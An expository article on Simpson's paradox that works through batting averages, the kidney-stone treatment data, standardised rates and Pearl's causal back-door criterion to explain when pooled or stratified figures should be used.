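# Simpson's paradox and the choice between pooled and stratified figures

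## How pooled and stratified figures can disagree and both be correct

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison between two groups points one way in every subgroup of the data and the opposite way in the data as a whole. It appears in medical records, university admissions, unemployment figures and sport, and it can arise without any counting errors.

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) illustrated the paradox with the batting averages of two baseball players, Derek Jeter of the New York Yankees and David Justice of Atlanta, over two seasons. A player's batting average is his hits divided by his at-bats, the turns at the plate that count towards the average.

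| | Derek Jeter | David Justice |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 12/48 = .250 | 104/411 = .253 |
| 1996 | 183/582 = .314 | 45/140 = .321 |
| Both years | 195/630 = .310 | 149/551 = .270 |

Justice had a higher batting average than Jeter in both 1995 and 1996, but Jeter's average for the two years combined was much higher. Adding more data does not always remove the conflict. LibreTexts' *Beware of Simpson's Paradox*, a textbook page, adds 1997, when Justice led again, .329 to .291, but Jeter still led over all three years combined, .300 to .298.

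A *pooled figure* is a rate over all cases, such as Jeter's .310. *Stratified figures* give the same rate separately for each subgroup, or *stratum*. The *third variable* is the characteristic that divides the cases into strata, here the season. A *reversal* occurs when the comparison in every stratum points the opposite way from the pooled comparison.

Every number in the table is right. Jeter got a hit in a larger share of his at-bats over the two years combined, even though Justice had the higher batting average in each year.

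### Where the reversal comes from

Pearl (2013) says in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that students expect an association in combined data to be a weighted average of the associations in the parts. This is true of rates, but it is true of differences between rates only when both groups have the same weights.

Write $r_{A,i}$ for group A's rate in stratum $i$, and $w_{A,i}$ for the share of group A's cases that fall in that stratum. The shares add up to 1, and together they are the group's *mix*. The pooled rate is then a weighted mean of the stratum rates:

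$$R_A = \sum_i w_{A,i}\, r_{A,i}$$

Jeter had only 48 of his 630 at-bats in 1995, a year in which both men hit less well than in 1996. Justice had 411 of his 551 in that year. Putting their mixes into the formula gives

- Jeter: 0.0762 × .2500 + 0.9238 × .3144 = .3095
- Justice: 0.7459 × .2530 + 0.2541 × .3214 = .2704

Jeter had almost all of his at-bats in 1996, while Justice had three quarters of his in 1995. The pooled comparison is therefore mostly between Jeter's good season and Justice's poor one.

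A little algebra separates the two ingredients. Subtract one weighted mean from the other and rearrange:

$$R_A - R_B = \sum_i w_{A,i}\,(r_{A,i} - r_{B,i}) \; + \; \sum_i (w_{A,i} - w_{B,i})\, r_{B,i}$$

The sum on the left compares the groups stratum by stratum, and the sum on the right depends on the difference between their mixes. With Justice as A and Jeter as B, the stratum-by-stratum part is +.004 and the mix part is −.043, so Justice's pooled average is .039 lower than Jeter's.

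A much smaller difference in mix can be enough. Soetewey (2026), in *Why the overall rate can flip*, builds a model with an easy and a hard university department. The easy department admits 72% of group A's applicants and 70% of group B's, and the hard one admits 22% and 20%, so A leads by two points in both. Because the departments' rates are 50 points apart, each extra percentage point of A's applicants who choose the hard department lowers A's overall rate by half a point. If the percentage of applicants choosing the hard department is more than four points higher in A than in B, A's pooled rate falls below B's.

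A reversal can occur even when the totals are balanced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, *Simpson's Paradox*, describes a hypothetical university where History hires 1 of 5 men and 2 of 8 women, and Geography hires 6 of 8 men and 4 of 5 women. Thirteen men and thirteen women apply, and each department receives thirteen applications. Women are hired at a higher rate in both departments, yet the university hires seven men and six women. This happens because eight of the women but only five of the men apply to History, where jobs are scarcer. The reversal would remain if every count were multiplied by a thousand, so small samples don't explain it.

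The disagreement can be extreme, with almost no limit. The same entry gives bounds that the mathematician Colin Blyth derived in 1972. They allow an option to have twice its rival's success rate in every stratum but a pooled rate close to zero, while the rival's pooled rate is close to one half.

### When a reversal is impossible

Equal mixes rule it out. If $w_{A,i} = w_{B,i} = w_i$ in every stratum, the mix part of the difference disappears and what remains is

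$$R_A - R_B = \sum_i w_i\,(r_{A,i} - r_{B,i})$$

If A leads in every stratum, every bracket is positive, and the pooled difference must be positive too.

A reversal is also impossible when every stratum rate of one group exceeds every stratum rate of the other:

$$\min_i r_{A,i} > \max_i r_{B,i}$$

A group's pooled rate is a weighted mean of its stratum rates, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If group A leads group B in every stratum, the pooled figures can therefore reverse that order only if A's lowest rate is below B's highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) adds the converse, that if one group leads in every stratum but the two ranges overlap, some choice of stratum sizes will produce a reversal with exactly those rates. Justice's .253 in 1995 was well below Jeter's .314 in 1996, so a reversal was possible.

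When a third variable has no bearing on the outcome, each group's rate is the same in every stratum, so the group with the higher rate in one stratum also has the higher rate in the others and in the pooled figures. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) lists this case and the same mix of strata in each group as the circumstances in which stratifying leaves a comparison unchanged.

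Experimenters can ensure that the groups they compare have the same mix of people. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), the statistician Udny Yule imagined a trial of an antitoxin against a disease that killed women more often than men. If doctors gave the antitoxin mostly to men, it would appear to cure people even if it did nothing. Yule proposed treating the same proportion of each sex.

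That remedy covers only the characteristics an experimenter thinks of. Random assignment also covers the others, because a coin toss does not depend on a patient's sex, age, severity of illness or anything else, so each characteristic has the same expected share in both arms of the trial. In a single trial, chance may still put more of the severe cases in one arm, though such imbalances tend to shrink as the trial grows. Random assignment also equalises only characteristics that were already fixed when it took place. If a treatment changes blood pressure and an analyst later divides the patients by blood pressure, the share of patients in each blood pressure group can differ considerably between the arms, even in a flawless trial.

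### Standardised rates

Where nobody assigned anything at random, an analyst can still equalise the mixes by calculation. A *standardised rate* is an average of stratum rates in which both groups get the same mix. For a *reference mix* with shares $m_i$,

$$S_A = \sum_i m_i\, r_{A,i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_B = \sum_i m_i\, r_{B,i}$$

One possible reference mix is the two players' combined at-bats, 459 in 1995 (38.9%) and 722 in 1996 (61.1%). With this mix, Jeter's standardised average is .289 and Justice's is .295. Justice would lead under any reference mix, because the standardised gap is a weighted mean of his leads of .003 in 1995 and .007 in 1996. If each player had led in one season, the choice of mix could decide who leads overall. Soetewey thinks no single reference mix is correct and that it is better to show the results under several.

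The drawback of standardising is that the resulting two-year averages, .289 and .295, are hypothetical. They assume that each player would have kept the same average in each season over a different number of at-bats. Jeter's figure also places 38.9% of the weight on his 1995 season, when he had 48 at-bats. One more hit that year would have raised his 1995 average to .271, above Justice's, and eliminated the reversal.

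### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether equalising the mixes makes sense depends on how the third variable relates to the other two. Three kinds of relation matter most.

A *confounder* affects both which option a case gets and how the case turns out. People who sleep in their clothes wake up with headaches more often than people who undress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to drinking the night before, which affects both whether people undress and whether they wake up with a headache. Among people who drank the same amount, the association disappears.

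A *mediator* is a third variable through which the option affects the outcome. Tu and colleagues simulated data on 1,000 men to study whether low birth weight is associated with high blood pressure in later life. In the pooled data, 27.2% of the men with low birth weight had high blood pressure, compared with 36.2% of the others. But the low-birth-weight group had the higher rate both among men weighing up to 90 kg (23.1% against 19.9%) and among heavier men (56.9% against 55.0%). Small babies tend to grow into smaller adults. If that is one way birth weight affects blood pressure, adult weight is a mediator, and comparing men of equal adult weight removes part of the effect under study.

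A *collider* is a variable that two others influence, and those two become associated when someone divides the cases by it. Pearl's example is a pair of independent coin tosses. Among the cases with at least one tail, if the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails, but if the first shows tails, the second is still equally likely to show either. The tosses are therefore associated within this group, even though they are independent across all cases.

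### Associations that vanish and associations that reverse

The paradox was described long before Blyth named it in 1972. Karl Pearson reported a case in 1899, and the web page *Simpson paradox* gives his correlations between the length and breadth of skulls as 0.087 among men, −0.042 among women and 0.197 with the sexes pooled. Yule followed in 1903 with a general treatment of what he called the mixing of distinct records. In 1934 Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel set their readers an exercise on tuberculosis deaths in 1910. The death rate was lower in Richmond than in New York among African Americans and among whites, but higher in Richmond overall. Cohen and Nagel asked whether tuberculosis therefore caused greater mortality in Richmond, and whether the two populations were comparable. Edward Simpson's short paper of 1951 drew wide attention to the problem.

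Of these early cases, only Cohen and Nagel's is a reversal. In Pearson's and Yule's examples, pooling creates the association, so Pearl's grouping of them with Simpson's as associations that disappear on pooling fits Simpson's medical example better. In Yule's illustration, half of all fathers and sons have some attribute, only a tenth of mothers and daughters have it, and it does not run in families. When the father–son and mother–daughter records are mixed in equal numbers, 43% of the children whose parent has the attribute have it too, compared with 30% of all children, so the attribute appears to be inherited. Yule proved that the size of such a spurious association is proportional to the product of the third variable's associations with each of the other two, so it disappears if either of them is zero.

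When there is no difference within the strata, a difference in mix creates an association in the pooled figure. When there is a difference within the strata, the mix can cancel it exactly, so that the pooled figure shows no association, or outweigh it, so that the association reverses. A reversal is more dangerous in practice, because someone who reads only the pooled figure may prefer the option that does worse in every stratum.

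Good and Mittal (1987), in *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables*, described a wider class, the amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled measure of association lies outside the range of the stratum measures. This can happen even when both groups have the same mix of strata, if the measure is the odds ratio (the odds of success in one group divided by the odds in the other). For example, two strata of equal size might have success rates of 90% against 50% and 50% against 10%. The odds ratio is 9 in each stratum, but the pooled rates are 70% against 30%, which gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. The difference in rates is 40 points both within each stratum and in the pooled data. Anyone who reports an odds ratio therefore has to state whether it is pooled or stratified, even for a perfectly balanced trial.

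### Which figure to report

The MAA also discussed a more consequential example than the baseball one, a comparison by Cari Tuna of *The Wall Street Journal*. American unemployment stood at 10.2% in late 2009, below the peak of 10.8% in the recession of 1982. Yet within each educational group, the unemployment rate was higher in 2009. The workforce by then included more graduates, who have the lowest unemployment, and fewer high school dropouts, who have the highest. The pooled rate is a good choice for someone who wants to know what share of the workforce is out of work, but not for someone who wants to know how workers with a given education are faring.

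Arah (2008) argues in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox* that the central question is whether to use the combined or the subgroup estimate, and that causal knowledge has to settle it. Dong, Cai and Zhao reply in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding cannot account for every case. Whatever the right rule is, someone applies one before most readers see any figures. Both sets of figures are correct, but a reader given only the two-season batting totals, 195/630 and 149/551, cannot work out who led in either season, and a reader given only the yearly averages cannot work out the totals.

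## The view that like should be compared with like: the kidney-stone treatments

Medical statisticians usually favour the stratified figures. A patient choosing between two treatments needs to know how each performs on similar cases, but a pooled success rate also depends on how difficult the cases were. A surgeon who operates mostly on easy cases can have a better pooled record than a more skilful colleague who takes the hard ones. Statisticians can correct for this by comparing results among cases of similar difficulty before averaging.

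The idea is much older than the name Simpson's paradox. In December 1843 Edwin Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London that the average age at death could be used to compare the health of districts. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, describe the reply that the actuary Neison read to the society a few weeks later. Neison objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages, and calculated what each district's figure would have been with London's age distribution. Statisticians now call this method direct standardisation.

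Keiding and Clayton also reproduce a calculation that the Danish economist Harald Westergaard published in 1882. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 Danish doctors died. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, Westergaard expected 301 deaths, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But doctors spent about four fifths of those years in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher than in the country. When he used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the towns and the rural districts, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors looked healthier than their neighbours. The rural districts were the only area where more doctors died than expected, 74 against 53. Westergaard advised dividing the data until no disturbing cause remained. He thought that if further division did not change the result, this was a safe sign that none remained.

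Norton and Divine (2015), in *Simpson's paradox … and how to avoid it*, make the same case with patients in eight Dutch hospitals. Among those who received preventive antibiotics, 3.3% developed a urinary tract infection, compared with 4.6% of the others. But 87% of the patients on antibiotics were in hospitals where these infections were rare, compared with 32% of the rest. In the low-infection hospitals, the rate was 1.8% with antibiotics and 0.7% without. In the other hospitals, it was 13.3% with antibiotics and 6.5% without. Standardised to the combined mix of patients, the rates are 7.3% with antibiotics and 3.5% without. A doctor who relied on the pooled rates would therefore prescribe a drug whose users had about twice the infection rate of comparable patients.

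### The 1986 comparison

Nehmiz (2016), in *A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox*, writes that real examples of the paradox are rare. Many writers use one from a study of 1,052 patients with kidney stones. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared treatments to find out which was the most successful and cost-effective.

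In open surgery, the surgeon cuts through to the kidney. In percutaneous nephrolithotomy, the surgeon removes the stone through a small incision with a telescopic instrument. Extracorporeal shockwave lithotripsy breaks the stone up from outside the body, and the patient passes the fragments in the urine. Charig and colleagues counted a treatment as a success if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm.

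| Treatment | Successes | Success rate | Cost to the health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 273 of 350 | 78% | £3,500 |
| Keyhole surgery | 289 of 350 | 83% | £1,861 |
| Shockwave treatment | 301 of 328 | 92% | £1,789 |
| Keyhole and shockwave | 15 of 24 | 62.5% | £3,210 |

Shockwave treatment came out best, and the study concluded that it was the cheapest and quickest way to return patients to normal life. Discussions of Simpson's paradox mostly leave it out and compare the two operations, each performed on 350 patients. The keyhole operation had a success rate 4.6 percentage points higher than the other and cost little more than half as much.

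### Dividing the patients by stone size

In 1994 Steven Julious and Mark Mullee reanalysed these two groups in the *British Medical Journal*, dividing the patients by whether their stones were smaller than 2 cm. The first two rows below show their counts, as reproduced by Nehmiz. The shockwave counts come from Loukas and Chung's *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (2023).

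| | Small stones | Large stones | All stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81/87 = 93.1% | 192/263 = 73.0% | 273/350 = 78.0% |
| Keyhole surgery | 234/270 = 86.7% | 55/80 = 68.8% | 289/350 = 82.6% |
| Shockwave treatment | 200/204 = 98.0% | 101/124 = 81.5% | 301/328 = 91.8% |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on small stones, by 6.4 percentage points, and on large stones, by 4.3. But three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, which were harder to clear by either method, compared with fewer than a quarter of the keyhole patients. Splitting the pooled difference into two parts, as with the batting averages, gives open surgery a lead of 4.8 points from the comparison within strata and a deficit of 9.4 points from its mix of patients, so it trails by 4.6 points overall.

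The two groups together had 357 small stones (51%) and 343 large ones (49%). With that reference mix, the standardised rates are

- Open surgery: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%
- Keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

The pooled success rates were 78.0% for open surgery and 82.6% for percutaneous nephrolithotomy, and standardising nearly swaps them. Open surgery would also have the higher rate with any other mix of stone sizes, by between 4.3 and 6.4 percentage points.

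A standardised rate can also serve as a forecast. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou et al., 2012) warns that a hospital which switched every patient to the keyhole operation would find the results disappointing. If its patients had the same mix of stone sizes as these 700, it could expect a success rate of 77.9%, because about half of its keyhole patients would have large stones.

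A later commentary, *Confounding* (Bottou, 2018), states the assumption behind forecasts of this kind, which is that the way success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure stays the same when the mix of patients changes or doctors choose procedures differently. If so, an analyst can recombine the stratum rates to predict the results of any policy. Using open surgery only for large stones would succeed in 80.0% of the 700 cases, and using it only for small stones would succeed in 81.2%, figures that nobody could calculate from the pooled rates.

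Even someone who accepts the standardised figures need not prefer open surgery. It cost £1,639 more per patient for a success rate 5.4 percentage points higher, so each additional success would have cost about £30,500.

### How much could be chance

Bottou concludes from the divided table that open surgery was more successful for both sizes of stone, but the numbers are too small to be sure of that. A common test divides a difference by its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it. If two treatments were equally good, this ratio, called *z*, would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

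For the pooled rates, the difference is 4.6 points and the standard error 3.0, so *z* is 1.52. For the standardised rates, with $n_{A,i}$ patients from group A in stratum $i$, the standard error comes from

$$SE^2 = \sum_i m_i^2 \left( \frac{r_{A,i}(1-r_{A,i})}{n_{A,i}} + \frac{r_{B,i}(1-r_{B,i})}{n_{B,i}} \right)$$

This gives a standard error of 3.4 points and a *z* of 1.60. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for open surgery's standardised lead runs from −1.2 to 12.0 points. More than half of the variance comes from the 80 keyhole patients with large stones.

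Chance does not plausibly explain why the open-surgery cases were harder. Small stones made up 25% of the open-surgery cases and 77% of the keyhole cases, and across both operations, treatment succeeded for 88% of small stones but only 72% of large ones. These figures are strong evidence that the pooled comparison is unfair to open surgery, although the evidence that open surgery is better is weak.

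The case for shockwave treatment is firmer. It had the highest success rate for both sizes of stone, and its standardised rate, using the same reference mix, is 89.9%. That is 12.0 points above keyhole surgery (*z* = 3.7) and 6.7 above open surgery (*z* = 2.5). Loukas and Chung use a method that gives every treatment the same mix of stones while altering the data as little as possible. They estimate that the odds of success with shockwave treatment are 2.60 times those with keyhole surgery, up from 2.35 before the adjustment. However, the 24 patients who had both treatments belong to neither group, and their low success rate suggests that they were difficult cases. Counting them all as shockwave patients would lower its pooled rate from 91.8% to 89.8%. The main finding of the 1986 study still holds after the adjustment that reverses the order of the other two treatments.

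### What else differed between the groups

The open operations date from 1972 to 1980 and the keyhole operations from 1980 to 1985. Period is therefore a second possible confounder, and it is hard to say which operation it favoured. Better anaesthesia and aftercare in the 1980s would have helped the keyhole patients, but their surgeons were still learning a new technique, and better imaging might have revealed fragments that doctors would have missed a decade earlier. Westergaard's advice to keep dividing doesn't help, because if the patients were divided by period, almost every stratum would contain only one operation.

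The dates also cast doubt on the usual explanation of why the groups had such different stones. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* and Bottou's commentary both say that doctors chose the milder operation for the easier cases. If the keyhole operations began only when the open ones ended, few of these patients' doctors can have been choosing between the two. Perhaps having a less drastic operation encouraged doctors to treat small stones they would once have left alone, but that is a guess.

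Dividing the patients by stone size still makes sense, whatever caused the imbalance, because the size of a stone before treatment affected the outcome and, as Norton and Divine require of a confounder, was not caused by the treatment. The dates are a bigger problem for Bottou's assumption that the relation between condition, procedure and outcome was stable, since both surgery and aftercare may have changed between 1972 and 1985.

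Dividing the operations more finely weakens the result further. Open surgery covered several procedures, and Loukas and Chung list most of them separately, but not ureterolithotomy, the removal of a stone from the ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder). Subtracting their counts from the totals shows that there were 43 of these operations, all for small stones and all successful. Without them, open surgery succeeded on 38 of 44 small stones, or 86.4%, compared with 86.7% for keyhole surgery. Open surgery no longer leads on small stones, so strictly speaking there is no reversal, and its standardised lead shrinks from 5.4 percentage points to about 2. Whether an analyst should leave out the 43 depends on how many of the keyhole patients had similar stones in the ureter, which cannot be worked out from the counts.

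Loukas and Chung do find a reversal for the most common type of open operation, which 231 patients had. Its odds of success were 0.54 times those of keyhole surgery before adjustment and 1.28 times afterwards. But only 13 of the 231 patients had small stones. The operation succeeded in 12 of them, and one more failure would have lowered its success rate for small stones to 85%, below that of keyhole surgery.

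Bottou suggests another possible confounder, the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could have affected both the choice of operation and its result. Nobody knows whether allowing for it would reverse the conclusion again. He proposes assigning treatments at random, though he asks whether anyone can stop doctors from doing what they believe is best for their patients.

Charig, by then a consultant urologist at Epsom General Hospital, answered Julious and Mullee in the same journal, in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (1995), under the heading "Multiple regression would confound the clinicians". Multiple regression adjusts for several variables by fitting an equation to the data, and the heading suggests a practical objection, that doctors would not be able to follow it. The objection has some merit, because a urologist can check the four fractions for small and large stones against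 the hospital's records but has to take the output of a regression largely on trust. However, comparing those fractions adjusts only for stone size, and these patients may have differed in several variables.

### Which likeness matters

The medical statisticians are right that nobody should choose between these operations on the pooled rates. The difference in stone size moved the comparison by 9.4 points, more than the gap between the treatments in either the pooled or the stratified figures. But anyone comparing like with like still has to decide which characteristics to match. Patients could be matched on stone size, period, type of operation or surgeon, and the kidney-stone result has already changed twice, first when the patients were divided by stone size and again when the ureter operations were left out. Westergaard's test does not settle the matter, since a result may stop changing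 only because nobody recorded the variable that would have changed it next.

An analyst can also stratify by the wrong variable. Norton and Divine sorted their Dutch hospitals by infection rate, the outcome they were studying, so a hospital's use of antibiotics may have helped determine its stratum. In the same article they warn against adjusting for a mediator. Following that advice requires knowing which variables affect which, and Nehmiz points out that this knowledge cannot come from the data alone.

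## The view that the causal story decides

If the data alone cannot show which variables affect which, the analyst has to supply that knowledge. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has built a second view of Simpson's paradox on this point, and Miguel Hernán, David Clayton and Niels Keiding took the same position in their 2011 article, *The Simpson's paradox unraveled*. In their view, an analyst can never tell from the numbers alone whether to use the pooled or the stratified figures. The choice depends on how the third variable came to be connected with the other two, so two tables with identical numbers may need opposite readings.

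### Simpson's patients and Simpson's playing cards

Edward Simpson came close to this view in 1951. One of his examples was an imaginary treatment that 40 of 52 patients receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces his counts of successes.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8/13 = 62% | 4/7 = 57% |
| Women | 12/27 = 44% | 2/5 = 40% |
| All patients | 20/40 = 50% | 6/12 = 50% |

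The treatment appears to help both men and women, but to make no difference to patients overall. Simpson thought nobody could sensibly reject a treatment that benefits both sexes, so he preferred the stratified figures.

His other example used the same numbers for a pack of cards. A baby has been playing with the pack, and some of the cards are dirty. As in any full pack, half of the 40 plain cards and half of the 12 court cards (kings, queens and jacks) are red. But among the dirty cards, 8 of the 13 plain cards and 4 of the 7 court cards are red, and among the clean cards, 12 of the 27 plain cards and 2 of the 5 court cards are red. Plain cards are therefore red more often than court cards in both strata. Simpson thought the combined table gave the sensible answer here, which is that a card's colour has nothing to do with its rank.

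The baby liked red cards and court cards. It dirtied 12 of the 26 red cards but only 8 of the 26 black ones, and 7 of the 12 court cards but only 13 of the 40 plain ones. Dirt is a collider because it is an effect of both colour and rank. Dividing the pack into dirty and clean cards creates an association between colour and rank that the whole pack does not have. In the medical example, sex is a confounder because it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Pearl remarks that this difference changed which table Simpson judged sensible but did not make him curious about why.

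Few statisticians of the time would have put the reason into words. Simpson's paper does not contain the word "causal", and Pearl found only two articles before the 1990s that linked the paradox to causation. One was by Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick, who decided against using causal language. Pearl's earlier report *Simpson's Paradox: An Anatomy* gives an example of an error that this reluctance led to. A 1975 textbook described an association between the amount of prenatal care and infant survival that disappeared within each clinic. The textbook warned that looking only at the combined table would lead to the wrong conclusion that survival was related to care. But survival *was* related to care in those data. The mistake would have been to conclude that care caused survival, and the statistical vocabulary of the 1970s had no accepted way to say this.

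### One table with two meanings

Pearl makes the argument with a table of 80 imaginary patients, in which the drug does worse in both strata but better overall.

| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18/30 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Women | 2/10 = 20% | 9/30 = 30% |
| All patients | 20/40 = 50% | 16/40 = 40% |

Men recover more often than women, with or without the drug, and are more likely to take it. A patient on the drug is therefore probably a man, who would have had a good chance of recovering anyway. If sex is the only confounder, the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for both men and women, and a doctor should not prescribe it.

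Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the rows divide patients by whether their blood pressure was normal or high a month after treatment began, instead of by sex. Suppose also that nothing else influenced both who took the drug and who recovered. Of the 40 patients on the drug, 30 ended up with normal blood pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 others, and the drug caused the difference. Patients with normal blood pressure recover much more often. The drug also does some harm by another route, so patients who take it recover less often than others with the same blood pressure, but the benefit from lowering blood pressure is larger. Overall, the drug raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 50%, so the doctor should prescribe it.

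The formula that splits a pooled difference into two parts gives the same result whether the strata are sexes or levels of blood pressure. The comparison within strata contributes −10 points and the difference in mix contributes +20, so the drug leads by 10 points overall. If the strata are men and women, the 20 points reflect who chose the drug rather than any benefit from it. If the strata are levels of blood pressure, the drug produced the 20 points by lowering blood pressure, and an analyst who equalised the mixes would remove the larger part of its effect.

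### Seeing and doing

Pearl explains the difference by distinguishing between seeing that someone took a drug and giving it to them. The ordinary conditional probability $P(Y \mid X)$ is the share of people with outcome $Y$ among those who happened to have treatment $X$. He writes $P(Y \mid do(X))$ for the share who would have the outcome if we gave everyone the treatment. In the table with men and women, the drug takers' recovery rate is 50%, but if we gave everyone the drug, only 40% would recover.

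The two differ because the patients in the table chose whether to take the drug, and men chose it more often. A doctor who prescribes it to a new patient overrides that choice, so being a man is no longer linked to taking the drug. A randomised trial actually breaks the link by assigning the drug at random. Without randomisation, an analyst needs another way to work out which associations would remain if people had not chosen for themselves.

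### The back-door criterion

Pearl's method starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects and never form a loop. A *path* is any chain of arrows that connects the treatment with the outcome, whichever way the arrows point. Paths whose arrows all point from the treatment towards the outcome carry the treatment's effect. A *back-door path* starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, and can make the treatment and outcome correlated even if the treatment has no effect.

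A path is open if it carries an association and blocked if it does not. A confounder or mediator leaves a path open until the analyst stratifies by it, whereas a collider blocks a path until the analyst stratifies by it or by one of its effects.

For a treatment $X$, an outcome $Y$ and a single third variable $Z$, the *back-door criterion* requires that

1. $Z$ is not an effect of $X$, direct or indirect, and
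2. $Z$ blocks every back-door path between $X$ and $Y$.

If both conditions hold, the analyst can calculate the effect of the treatment from the stratified figures with the *adjustment formula*:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\, P(Z=z)$$

This is a standardised rate whose reference mix is the mix of the whole population. The pooled rate uses the same stratum rates but weights them by $P(Z=z \mid X)$, the mix of the people who actually had the treatment. For Simpson's 52 patients, of whom 20 are men and 32 women, the formula gives

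- Treated: 20/52 × 61.5% + 32/52 × 44.4% = 51.0%
- Untreated: 20/52 × 57.1% + 32/52 × 40.0% = 46.6%

The treatment therefore raises the chance of success by 4.4 percentage points, if sex is the only confounder and the counts are reliable estimates.

Sex passes both tests because treatment does not change it and stratifying by sex blocks the only back-door path, treatment ← sex → recovery. Blood pressure after treatment fails the first test because the drug affects it. That example has no back-door path to block, so the pooled figures show the drug's total effect.

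For the playing cards, the only path is rank → dirt ← colour. Dirt is a collider, so the path is blocked as long as nobody divides the pack by it, and the pooled figures are right. Because the counts match the medical ones, the adjustment formula would again give 51.0% and 46.6%. An analyst who trusted these figures would believe that plain cards were 4.4 points more likely to be red than court cards, although half of each are red.

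Dividing patients by something that happened before treatment can introduce bias, although many people consider it safe. Pearl's diagrams include an example. Suppose that anxious people are more likely to take a drug, and that people with an underlying illness are less likely to recover. Anxiety and illness are independent, and each affects half of patients. Before treatment, people see a doctor if they have either one. Among those who saw a doctor, half of the anxious people are ill, but all of the others are. A drug that did nothing would look beneficial in this group, because the people taking it would be less likely to be ill. The earlier visit is a collider on the path drug ← anxiety → visit ← illness → recovery, and the pooled comparison is fair without stratifying by it.

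A variable that arises after treatment can also be the right one to stratify by. Suppose richer patients are more likely to get a drug and eat better during the following weeks, and wealth affects recovery only through diet. As long as the drug does not affect what patients eat, an analyst should compare those with similar diets.

Sometimes neither table gives the right answer, also because of the causal story: a back-door path stays open whether or not the analyst divides the data by the third variable. The kidney-stone data may be an example. The two operations date from different years, so if the state of medicine at the time affected success, the path operation ← period → success is open, and dividing by stone size does not block it. The analyst cannot stratify by period either, because the adjustment formula needs a success rate for each operation in every stratum, and each period has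 only one of the operations.

### The causal sure-thing principle

It sounds impossible for a drug to harm both men and women yet benefit people in general. Pearl thinks this intuition is correct, and that people go wrong only when they apply it to rates that do not measure causal effects. He proves a theorem he calls the sure-thing principle. If an action raises the probability of an event in every subpopulation, it also raises that probability in the whole population, provided the action does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes.

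The proof is short. Let $F$ stand for being female. For a drug $C$ and recovery $E$,

$$P(E \mid do(C)) = P(E \mid do(C), F)\,P(F \mid do(C)) + P(E \mid do(C), \lnot F)\,P(\lnot F \mid do(C))$$

The same equation holds for withholding the drug, with $\lnot C$ in place of $C$. The drug does not change anyone's sex, so $P(F \mid do(C))$ and $P(F \mid do(\lnot C))$ both equal $P(F)$. Both equations therefore give the two sexes the same weights, so if the drug lowers the chance of recovery for each sex, it must also lower the overall chance. This is the rule that equal mixes prevent a reversal, applied to effects instead of observed rates.

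The proviso fails when the drug changes the relative sizes of the strata. In the blood-pressure version of Pearl's table, 75% of patients have normal blood pressure with the drug and 25% without it, so the two averages weight the strata differently and a reversal is possible. The theorem would still hold if a drug raised some patients' blood pressure and lowered that of an equal number of others, because the proviso concerns only the sizes of the strata.

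The same proviso answers an objection from Colin Blyth, who named the paradox. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage had proposed that someone who would prefer an option if they knew an event had occurred, and also if they knew it had not, should prefer it when they don't know. Blyth thought reversals were a counterexample. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a gambler who knows which of two hospitals a patient is in should always bet on the recovery of a treated patient over an untreated one, yet a gambler who does not know the hospital may do better to bet on an untreated patient. The gambler is not treating anyone, and treated patients are more likely to be in the hospital where fewer people recover. The two bets therefore involve different mixes of patients, whereas Savage had tacitly assumed that the choice would not change the mix.

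### When the strata mislead: SAT scores and grade inflation

Real examples in which the stratified figures are misleading are less familiar than the kidney stone example. One comes from the SAT, an American test for university applicants. *Monotone regrouping, regression, and Simpson's Paradox* (Rinott and Tam, 2003) compares average scores in 1992 and 2002 among students with the same high school grades. The table shows the verbal scores.

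| High school grade | Average score, 1992 | Average score, 2002 | Change in score | Share of students, 1992 | Share of students, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 619 | 607 | −12 | 5% | 7% |
| A | 575 | 565 | −10 | 12% | 17% |
| A− | 546 | 538 | −8 | 14% | 17% |
| B | 486 | 479 | −7 | 52% | 47% |
| C | 434 | 424 | −10 | 17% | 11% |
| All students | 500 | 504 | +4 | | |

Scores fell by 7 to 12 points in every grade band, but the average for all students rose by 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia prints these bands with an overall rise from 501 to 516, but those two averages are from the mathematics test. The averages in the last row come from *Scholastic Assessment Test score averages for college-bound seniors, by sex*. They are consistent with the band scores, which give averages of about 503 in 1992 and 507 in 2002 when weighted by each band's share of students.

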